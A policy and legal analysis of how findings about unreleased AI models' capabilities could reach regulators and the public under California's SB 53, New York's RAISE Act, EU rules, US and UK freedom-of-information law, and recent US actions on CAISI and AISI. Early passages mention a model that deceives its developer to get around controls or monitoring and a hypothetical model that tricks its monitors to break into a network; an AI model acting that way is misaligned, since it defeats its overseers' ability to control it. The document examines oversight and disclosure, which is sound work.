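The developer might decide that its staff supervise the model too closely for any of this to happen. It could then report, perhaps honestly, a low risk from internal use without describing the network test, so nobody at the office would learn that the model could take over a network. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose.

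Incident reports wouldn't fill this gap. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". If a developer finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of the incidents that count involve death, injury or other catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but this doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behavior. If the hypothetical model had tricked its monitors and broken into the network during ordinary coding work, the developer might have had to report it. Here, the testers told the model to attack, so the developer has no incident to report.

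The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Only officials with a specific need to know may see the internal-use reports, because the legislature found that disclosure could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. The attorney general and the emergency office may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the provision that allows this doesn't mention internal-use summaries. Other law might let the office share those summaries, but SB 53 doesn't clearly authorize sending them to CAISI.

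Employees are another possible source. A developer can't use a contract to stop employees who handle critical safety risks from warning the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public, and it can't retaliate against them for doing so. A tester who thought the company was hiding the March result might be protected if the danger was serious enough. These protections don't cover telling a journalist, and the employee's report is also exempt from the public-records law.

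SB 53 also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If such a contract forbade a developer to reveal a test result, the developer could leave that result out of its California reports. The nondisclosure terms planned under Executive Order 14409 may not restrict developers in this way, since they are mainly meant for officials.

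### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report that the governor signed amendments the following March. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the amended law uses California's definitions and requires the same kinds of reports. The law applies from January 1, 2027, so it currently requires nothing of the hypothetical developer.

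Once in effect, the New York law will cover only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A company could avoid it by keeping a model away from any New York staff, but that may be inconvenient for a large developer with an office there. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation, as in California, and up to $3 million for later ones.

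A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened or having good reason to believe it has. Summaries of internal-use risk are due every three months, as in California, but the New York office must agree to any different schedule.

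New York's office will also have more freedom to share what it learns. It may send internal-use summaries and incident reports to other government bodies. If a summary described the network test, the office could pass it to CAISI, which could then ask the developer for voluntary access to the model.

The public-records exemption is flawed because it covers assessments of internal-use risk "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as covering the summaries, since the same law requires the office to set up a confidential way of submitting them. Until someone fixes the wording or a court rules on it, a journalist could argue that the summaries are not exempt.

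### Can an authority make a finding public?

None of these laws requires an authority to confirm what an unreleased model can do. The two state offices couldn't confirm it independently, because the laws give them no power to test models. If New York's office announced that a model could take over a corporate network, it would be repeating the developer's own assessment. Only the EU AI Office has the legal power to run the model and get its own result.

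The AI Office would then face confidentiality rules. The European Union's *Article 78* requires the Commission and other authorities to respect the confidentiality of what they learn in their work, and in particular to protect trade secrets, intellectual property, inspections and security interests. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, the purpose is to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

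Article 78 doesn't forbid every public statement. The AI Office could try to publish a general conclusion that revealed no trade secrets and didn't help attackers, but the developer of the hypothetical model would probably object that the model's existence was itself a trade secret. The same problem affects the Commission's public list of systemic-risk models, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets when it publishes the list. Listing a model would confirm that it existed and was powerful, without confirming any particular ability.

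The Digital Omnibus comes closer to requiring publication. When the AI Office uses its new powers over AI systems to find a violation or make a company's promises binding, it must publish the decision, including the names of the parties and the main content. The decision could mention a capability if it was relevant to the case. But this can only happen once there is a case, and the AI Office must still consider the company's interest in confidentiality.

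The two states' ban on false statements could also lead to a public finding. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban isn't limited to deployed models. If the hypothetical developer announced that none of its models could carry out a serious cyberattack, California's attorney general could sue, and evidence about the March test might become public in court. The wording could also cover a company that exaggerated how dangerous a model was. But California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the ban doesn't apply to a company that says nothing. The attorney general would also need evidence about the model, which the emergency office's summaries might not contain.

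Routine publication will be much less informative. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual report on incidents, with information anonymized and combined and internal-use summaries left out. New York's annual report, due from 2028, can also include "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety". On its face, this would let the office name a model and describe what it can do, as long as doing so didn't compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The office may also consider rules that make developers publish more. Of the three laws, New York's offers the most promising route to public disclosure, but nobody knows yet how the office will use these powers.

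### What researchers want developers to disclose

The simplest way for the public to learn about an internal model is for its developer to publish the information. California's and New York's confidentiality rules restrict officials but don't stop a company from releasing its own summary. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers base public reports on their confidential quarterly reports, with sensitive parts removed.

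They propose 15 questions about models that developers use for what they call "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data and testing other models. They include models that the public can also use, because a model on sale can do sensitive work inside the company too. The questions cover capabilities, use, safety measures and internal rules. Because companies might find all 15 too burdensome, the researchers pick out four that they think offer the most benefit for the least trouble:

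- Which worrying behaviors does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

An answer to the question about capabilities would reveal the most about the March finding. It could disclose that an internal model was far better at hacking than anything on sale, without explaining how the model broke in. Anthropic has already made a similar disclosure about the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview, publishing detailed benchmark results and reporting a large jump in hacking ability. Such a public statement would also make it easier for an institute to comment, because the model's existence would no longer be secret.

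The researchers want companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. They prefer regular reports to system cards, which companies publish only when they release a model and which may therefore never cover a model kept for internal use. The public would get a general version of each report, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details.

Publishing more could alert competitors to a new model months before launch, or show attackers how a company monitors its systems. A company that revealed it was shifting computing power to internal research might push its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues think redactions and short delays can handle most of these problems. That seems right for capabilities, because a company can say that a model is good at hacking without revealing how it built the model.

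Accuracy is harder to ensure because, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, a developer could understate its models' risks if nobody outside can check. They still think developers have little incentive to mislead, partly because SB 53 makes them publish safety frameworks, which create a written record. This is too optimistic, since a framework describes how a company promises to manage risk and can't show whether a later claim about a particular model is true. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53, so it may be hard to prove that a company broke its framework. The ban on false statements is a stronger deterrent, but only if someone can find out what the model does.

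## Legal limits on what an institute can disclose

Suppose a developer lets CAISI and AISI test Model X, which it has not announced. During the tests, the model takes over a simulated corporate network without human help. A journalist hears a rumor about this and asks each institute whether it tested Model X and whether the model took over the network.

Neither US nor British law requires a press officer to answer a journalist's questions. The journalist can make a freedom-of-information request, which the government must process, but this gives a right only to recorded information. CAISI could reject the question "Did Model X take over the network?", but it would have to search its files if the journalist requested "all evaluation reports on Model X". In Britain, the department that runs AISI would have to do much the same.

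Confirming that Model X exists raises a different legal problem from confirming what it can do. An institute knows about the model only because the developer disclosed it, but it learned what the model can do from its own tests. Laws on commercial secrets mostly cover information that companies hand over, so they protect the fact that the model exists better than they protect the test result.

### What binds CAISI's staff

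CAISI's agreement with the developer might forbid it to name Model X. If the agreement is legally binding, the developer could sue for breach. If it is only a memorandum of understanding like the ones from 2024, the developer's main remedy is to stop providing models. Either way, an agency can't exempt its records from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) just by promising to keep them secret, though courts may consider the promise when they decide whether a company's information is confidential.

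With or without an agreement, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose information about a company's trade secrets, processes or operations, among other things, unless another law authorizes the disclosure. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of the job. Prosecutions are very rare, but a company can ask a court to stop a disclosure that would break the Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). Agencies also generally have to warn a company before they release its confidential information under FOIA.

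Competitors would like to know that an unannounced model exists, so a CAISI employee who confirmed it without the developer's consent would be taking a real legal risk. It is less clear whether the Act prohibits disclosing a test result. The Act covers what officials learn from an agency's own "examination or investigation", as well as what companies submit, but a score on a government hacking test is not obviously a secret about how the company operates.

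Companies get more protection from a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The statute that authorizes CRADAs bars the laboratory from disclosing its partner's confidential commercial information. It also allows the laboratory to withhold the results of the joint research for up to five years, if those results would have been confidential had the partner supplied them. Under a CRADA, CAISI might be able to withhold even its own score for Model X from a FOIA requester.

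CAISI's agreements with developers are probably not CRADAs. NIST called the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda of understanding and described the May 2026 ones only as "agreements". CAISI did sign a CRADA in March 2026 with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose software lets people test models while keeping the models and data confidential. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) used the term in its headline. An agreement's label doesn't determine its legal status, though, and NIST has not published the developers' agreements.

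Classification can cover both of the journalist's questions. Under Executive Order 13,526, an authorized official may classify information that the government produces or controls if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The information must also fall into one of the order's categories, which include technology related to national security and weaknesses in infrastructure. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and the tests that identify covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409 are classified. If Model X took over the network in one of those tests, an employee who told the journalist could lose a security clearance and might face prosecution.

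### A request under the American FOIA

If the journalist asks for CAISI's reports on Model X, the center must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Since 2016, to withhold records under an exemption, the agency has also had to foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law prohibits the release. Four of the nine exemptions are the most relevant here.

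Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, along with confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a "person", which can be a company but not a federal agency. For decades, courts usually asked whether release was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in from food stamps and a grocery trade group fought the release. The Court ruled for the trade group, holding that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government with an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Three justices would also have required some genuine harm to the company.

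The developer of Model X would easily pass this test if it had told outsiders about the model only under nondisclosure agreements. It wouldn't have to prove that it would lose business if the institute confirmed what the model can do, although some judges have still asked about harm because of the 2016 amendment.

CAISI's score is harder to withhold under Exemption 4 because CAISI produced it. Courts have generally refused to apply the exemption to an agency's own analysis unless the analysis would reveal what a company had submitted. A statement that the model completed every step of an attack might therefore fall outside the exemption, while a description of the model's design would fall within it. CAISI could lawfully release the score with the model's name and design blacked out, but this would be almost useless to the journalist, who wants to know about Model X.

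Exemption 1 covers classified information. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, restated the rule that agencies may withhold information if it meets the substantive criteria of Executive Order 13,526 and officials have properly classified it. Judges usually defer to agencies about the danger of disclosure, but they expect an explanation. In September 2025, a judge rejected the national intelligence office's reasons as "little more than boilerplate language" (Department of Justice, 2025).

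Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Courts have accepted the CRADA statute for this purpose but not the Trade Secrets Act, which is too broad. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also qualifies, and protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government under it. If the developer used that Act to report software flaws that Model X had found, CAISI would have to withhold those details.

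Exemption 5 protects the government's internal discussions, including legal advice and the opinions that staff exchange before a decision. It could cover an email in which a CAISI analyst argued about whether to alert the White House. The exemption generally doesn't cover the facts in a finished report, and an agency must release those facts if it can separate them from the protected material.

None of these four exemptions has a general public-interest test, so a judge couldn't order CAISI to release a properly classified report on the grounds that every hospital in the country needed to know about Model X.

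The journalist may also wait a long time. Agencies are supposed to respond within 20 working days, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal 2025. Simple requests to the Department of Education took 171 days on average. By then, the developer may have released Model X and replaced it.

### The same request in Britain

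The British Freedom of Information Act 2000 requires a department to confirm or deny that it holds requested information and, if it does, to supply it. Exemptions can remove either duty. Some exemptions are absolute, while others are qualified, which means the department must disclose the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

| Section | What it protects | Public-interest test |
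|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from or about MI5, MI6, GCHQ and other listed security bodies | No |
| 24 | Other information, where national security requires an exemption | Yes |
| 41 | Information from someone else, if disclosing it would be an actionable breach of confidence | Not in the Act, but the law of confidence has its own |
| 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would probably harm someone's commercial interests | Yes |
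| 22A | Research that is still under way and due for publication, if release would probably harm the research or those involved | Yes |

AISI is not one of the security bodies listed in section 23, but it works closely with some of them. The National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. If the centre helped AISI test Model X, at least some passages of the report might relate to GCHQ closely enough for the absolute exemption to apply. Otherwise the department would have to rely on section 24 and weigh the public interest. A minister can sign a certificate that settles whether national security requires the exemption, although the requester can challenge it before a tribunal.

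Section 41 protects only information the department obtained from someone else, so it applies much more readily to the existence of Model X than to AISI's own score. Even the model's existence isn't fully protected, because a company that sues for breach of confidence can lose if the public interest in disclosure is strong enough. But the presumption favours confidentiality, whereas under the Act's qualified exemptions it favours disclosure.

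The department would probably use section 43 to withhold the score. Unlike Exemption 4 after *Argus Leader*, the part of section 43 that covers commercial interests requires a real risk of harm. The developer might say that the news would frighten customers or help competitors. The department would then have to weigh that harm, and the risk that developers would stop cooperating, against the public's interest in knowing that a private company has a model that can take over networks. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, can overrule the department and order disclosure.

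Section 22A could also delay an answer if AISI was still studying Model X and planned to publish a report. It applies even if the report will leave out the information the journalist wants. The department would still have to show that early release would probably do harm, and it would have to weigh the public interest.

The journalist might do better to ask for AISI's access agreement with the developer. In 2006, Derry City Council, which ran the local airport, argued before a British tribunal that section 41 protected its contract with Ryanair. The tribunal disagreed because the council had negotiated the terms with Ryanair rather than obtained them from it. By the same reasoning, AISI's parent department would struggle to use section 41 to withhold a clause about who may publish test results. It could still invoke commercial interests or national security, but would have to weigh the public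 interest in both cases.

Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, an AISI employee could commit a crime by making a damaging disclosure about defense, security or intelligence without authority. The employee could lawfully give a journalist the same facts if doing so was part of their official duties, which in practice means that someone senior had approved it. Freedom-of-information exemptions, by contrast, do not penalize officials who disclose information.

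### Neither confirming nor denying

In the United States, a refusal to say whether records exist is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency refused to say whether it had any. In 1976, a federal appeals court accepted that an agency could give this answer if the existence of records was itself secret, but required it to explain its reasons as fully as it safely could. Under British law, most exemptions, including sections 24 and 43, similarly let a department neither confirm nor deny that it holds information if either answer would cause the harm the exemption is meant to prevent.

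Even occasional denials make "no comment" more revealing. Suppose journalists ask AISI about 100 rumored models, of which it has tested 50. AISI declines to comment on those 50 and on 10 of the others, but denies having tested the remaining 40. Of the 60 models it declines to comment on, it has tested 50, so a journalist who hears "no comment" about Model X can be 83% confident that AISI tested it. If AISI never issued denials, the figure would be 50%.

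The same problem arises if AISI confirms that it tested Model X but won't discuss the network. If it has already said that weaker models failed, its silence about Model X suggests that the model succeeded.

AISI has confirmed results for some models, such as Claude Mythos Preview. It can do this without undermining its silence about others if it follows a rule that doesn't depend on what it is keeping secret, such as commenting only on models that their developers have announced. Its silence about Model X would then show only that the developer hadn't announced it. After the announcement, AISI would need a different rule, or journalists could draw conclusions from which announced models it discussed.

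A company could exploit a policy of never issuing denials by falsely telling investors that AISI had tested its secret model and found it alarmingly powerful. Correcting the claim would weaken the protection for models AISI really had tested.

In the United States, a requester can defeat a Glomar response by showing that the government has already officially acknowledged the specific fact. NIST has stated that CAISI tested unreleased models, but it named none, so that statement wouldn't help a journalist who asked about Model X. A system card that named CAISI as a tester wouldn't count as official acknowledgment either, because it comes from a company. But it would make it very hard for CAISI to argue that the test was the company's secret, so CAISI would need another reason, such as national security, to stay silent.

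### Protect Democracy v. Office of the National Cyber Director

A lawsuit in Washington is testing several of these exemptions. It concerns the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 and does not seek any model's test results. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sent its August 7 request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House; the White House science office; the Treasury; and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls at the Commerce Department. It did not send the request to NIST, which runs CAISI.

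According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the cyber director's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", the science office told the group to deliver its request another way, and the Treasury and the export-control bureau missed the 10-day deadline for deciding whether to speed up the request. Protect Democracy sued all four on September 1.

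The group also asked for a preliminary injunction. Its proposed order would require the agencies to finish their searches by September 15 and hand over the records by September 30, with an index explaining anything they withheld (Protect Democracy, 2026). The group argued that ordinary delays would make the records worthless, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and the government reviews each one under rules that outsiders cannot see.

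Protect Democracy tried to keep the case away from classified material. It sought the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants, and the criteria for deciding who gets early access, but not the classified benchmarks or the thresholds for covered models. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the executive order classifies only the benchmarking method. A White House official had also appeared to tell reporters in August that the framework was unclassified.

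The science office made the first release in September. Nearly all of its 132 pages were blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in it except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On September 15, the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories. The government answered on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives a detailed account of the letter and the index that came with it. The agencies had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page:

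- The framework itself is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 5.
- Another record is a draft, from May 24, of an executive order on AI security. It is also seven pages long and discusses legal authority. The government cited Exemption 5.
- The other 28 records, totaling 46 pages, are emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. The government cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 4.

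The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration refused despite a September agreement between the two sides. That agreement probably covered the search for records and the schedule, and an agency that agrees to process records can still claim exemptions from disclosure.

The index is more informative than a Glomar response would have been. It confirms that the framework exists and is seven pages long, and that officials were clearing partners for early access by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework. But it lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, although Protect Democracy had asked for records containing them.

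The government has a stronger case for withholding some of these records than others. A draft executive order that discusses legal questions is close to a typical example of what Exemption 5 protects. The government also has a good claim to withhold the lists of trusted partners, because it explained that they came from confidential customer lists, which companies normally keep private. After *Argus Leader*, that may be enough for Exemption 4.

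Withholding the framework is harder to defend under Exemption 5. The exemption covers presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberation, and the government invoked all three across the records it withheld. But a finished policy is generally not a deliberation. The administration also showed the text to outsiders. Several technology companies went to Washington on August 4 to review it, according to Forlini (2026), who described it as still a draft. The government's argument is stronger if it was a draft, but the index dates the document before the meeting and doesn't appear to call it one.

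Exemption 3 also seems a poor fit. The government relied on the 2015 cybersecurity statute, but a document explaining how companies submit models for review doesn't seem to be a threat indicator or a defensive measure, although parts of it might be.

Much therefore depends on Exemption 1. According to the letter, disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the framework later. Executive Order 13,526 allows officials to classify a record after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and under the direction of senior officials. If that happened here, the judge may want to know who made the decision and why. The companies' access is also hard to explain if the framework is classified, because people normally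 need a security clearance to see classified information.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by November 6. If Protect Democracy gets the framework, the public may learn whether it restricts what the government can publish about a model, but won't learn what any model can do.

### What the law forbids and what officials choose to withhold

A FOIA exemption allows the government to refuse a request but doesn't itself prohibit disclosure. In the US and UK, prohibitions come from other sources, such as the Trade Secrets Act, classification rules, the Official Secrets Act, the law of confidence and binding contracts. The government may still be free to release an analyst's opinion that falls under Exemption 5 in the US, or an unfinished study that falls under section 22A in the UK.

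Even most of the prohibitions depend on someone's decision. The developer can consent to the release of its own secrets, and the government can declassify a test result. An AISI employee can't reveal a sensitive finding on their own initiative, but a minister can authorize its release. Officials who say "We can't discuss that" often lack the authority to disclose information that the government could choose to release.

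Before its developer announces Model X, the institutes have a good legal reason not to confirm that they tested it, because doing so would reveal the developer's commercial secret. After the announcement, this reason largely disappears. CAISI would still have to protect details such as the model's design, but commercial secrecy law would give it much less reason to withhold an unclassified score from its own tests. AISI would be in a similar position, unless its agreement with the developer imposes a stricter rule.

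The journalist should therefore ask again on the day of the announcement, this time asking specifically whether the result is classified and whether the developer has refused consent or was never asked. If the result is unclassified and the developer doesn't object, the institute or someone above it is probably choosing to stay silent.

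## How governments control publication and sharing with allies

CAISI and AISI are both government bodies, so senior officials can stop them from publishing results that the law would let them release. The Trump administration reportedly did this to CAISI in June 2026. Officials can also influence which institutes get to test a model. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Most of what outsiders know about both cases comes from unnamed officials.

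### The halt to CAISI's public reports

Before the halt, CAISI was publishing evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported on risks in DeepSeek's models, and in April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST describes V4 Pro as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it, so people who doubted the results could test it themselves. Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, later reminded the commerce secretary that Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate".

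On June 9, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, they included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Hsiao (2026) noted in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the Journal relied on several unnamed people. The White House didn't deny the story. A spokeswoman told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

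Cairncross doesn't run the Commerce Department, so CAISI would have had to obey him only if Commerce's leaders agreed or the president backed him. It is unclear who at Commerce passed on the instruction.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. Budd (2026) asked them to allow CAISI to publish its research "to the extent possible", which leaves the administration to decide how much publication is possible. Four days later, his office described the letter in firmer terms, as a call for CAISI to "resume publishing its findings and evaluations" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

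Budd's letter and a later one from Khanna both cite the Journal's article, so they add no independent evidence that the halt happened. The Associated Press later reported as fact that the center had stopped publishing.

CAISI did publish some things after June. On July 23 it released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step network attack on average and finished it in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test, the models had to write working attacks on the engine that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so on about 20 of 41 tasks.

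The text of the study names Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, but refers to their rivals only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". The institutes tested those American models with some safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. The text shows that some American models are much better at hacking than Kimi K3, but not which ones. It therefore doesn't publicly confirm what any particular American model can do, and nobody could use it to prove or refute a company's claim that its model is the best in the world at hacking.

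NIST also lists an item about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and later drafts on testing methods. One draft, on measuring how much AI helps people do a task, is open for comment until February 2027. So the Associated Press overstated the change in November when it said the center had "stopped publishing its research". The evidence fits better with a halt on reports about American models, or with officials clearing each report before it comes out. Outsiders can't tell which without the text of the instruction.

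The halt may have made little practical difference to someone who wants to know about an unreleased American model, because CAISI's recent public reports had concentrated on models that anyone could download. But it removed the prospect of more useful reports, a month after CAISI had announced testing agreements with three more American developers.

### Security reasons for the halt

According to the Journal, the instruction came as officials grew more worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A detailed test report could help such people by showing them which model to steal, which kinds of attack it carries out well, or how testers got it past an obstacle.

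This is a good reason to withhold details, but a weaker reason to withhold a short statement such as "We tested this model and it took over the network", especially if the developer has already announced the same thing. Anthropic had published an account of what Mythos Preview could do. Confirmation from CAISI would have been of little use to an attacker who had read that account, but it might have helped a hospital considerably in deciding whether to pay for urgent repairs.

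Budd accepted the security concern and welcomed a role for the National Security Agency. The senator's case for publishing was mostly about competition and Chinese products. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had let businesses avoid unsafe models. That argument doesn't easily apply to an unreleased American model, because no business can buy it yet. The better argument for publishing findings on such a model is that, apart from CAISI, nobody without a stake in the company can check its claims.

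The administration could also say that the government is still testing models in private. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with CAISI who said in July that it was continuing its tests. But the executive order gave the classified cyber tests to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Some officials complained to the Journal that this duplicated CAISI's work. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubts that CISA can do the job, since the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Outside experts cannot tell whether a secret test was done badly.

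### The secret framework and questions from Congress

On June 12, three days after the Journal's story, the Commerce Department cited a national security concern that it didn't disclose and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities quickly, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Officials later described the problem as a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way to get a model past its safeguards.

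Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some trusted partners on June 26, and Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, according to Transformer, but its evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision. CAISI could have told customers in an unclassified statement whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify switching off a product worldwide, but without one they had to take the government's word for it.

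On August 3, five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration about this episode. They accepted that the danger might have been real but objected to "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" decisions. They asked for an unclassified account, within 30 days, of how officials decide that a model is too risky, what role CAISI and other agencies play, and whether independent experts can take part in the testing. They also asked how the government would avoid cutting off allies, but they didn't ask for the test results. Their main concern was that customers might turn to Chinese models if they couldn't rely on American ones.

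The next day, by contrast, the White House met with industry to discuss its new framework for covered frontier models, which it had decided not to publish. Axios found that even allies outside the process would have to guess how the framework worked, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a "trusted partner" with early access. The European Union declined to comment and the British government didn't reply.

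Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that it was unclear whether the reason for the secrecy was national security, a wish to avoid input from outside experts, or something else.

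Stopping companies from building models that fall just outside the rules can't be the main reason for keeping the framework secret, because the companies get to read it. Secrecy from foreign governments or criminals makes more sense for the details of the tests, but the order classifies those separately. It is hard to see how a hostile government would benefit from learning, for example, whether CAISI may publish a result once a model is on sale.

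The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At the end of October, the administration refused to hand it over in Protect Democracy's lawsuit, The Information reported. If CAISI won't discuss a covered model, outsiders can't tell whether the framework forbids disclosure, the June instruction still applies, or the developer has objected.

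In an August 13 letter, Khanna asked more directly about publication, requesting that Commerce explain by September 1 why CAISI had been "blocked from publishing model assessment reports". Khanna also complained that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, even though it was supposed to study both under the Action Plan. The Kimi K3 evaluation may have omitted them simply because it was a preliminary study of hacking. But a separate study of censorship wouldn't have helped attackers, so the security argument doesn't explain why CAISI hasn't published one.

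### A reporting line to the White House

Khanna also asked why CAISI kept losing its directors. Transformer reported that the White House removed Collin Burns after four days as director, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. Khanna accused the White House of also forcing out Burns's successor, Chris Fall, although he wrote elsewhere in the same letter that Fall had resigned.

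Formally, the center's director answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. The White House could always have used that chain to stop a report. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center also reports informally to the White House, speaking anonymously to protect people who still worked there. That arrangement would give the White House a more direct way to stop a report. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

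An informal arrangement is harder to trace than an order from the commerce secretary, because a White House official might only have to say that a report looked unhelpful, and staff might drop it without recording why. ABC News reported that critics fear officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, wants nonpartisan experts to do this work. The former officials' account is evidence that the arrangement exists, but nobody has shown that it has changed a finding.

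Others think the center might gain prominence and money, both of which it could use, from being closer to the president. Transformer puts the center's funding for the year at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year government loan, and describes it as a bystander in the most important decisions of the summer. A center with more influence might persuade the White House to act on its findings, but it would still need the White House's permission to publish them, perhaps more often than before.

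### Keeping new models from AISI

In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to AISI. Citing the Financial Times, Jones (2026) describes this in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic had announced that the model was available only to some American organizations, and that the company was working with the US government to widen access to "domestic and international partners".

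About three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the United States had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs. The evidence for this request is stronger than for the June halt because it comes from sources in both governments. Politico had two unnamed sources, one of them a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

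The senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, the same week Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. The US government may have finished with Astra first, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official claimed.

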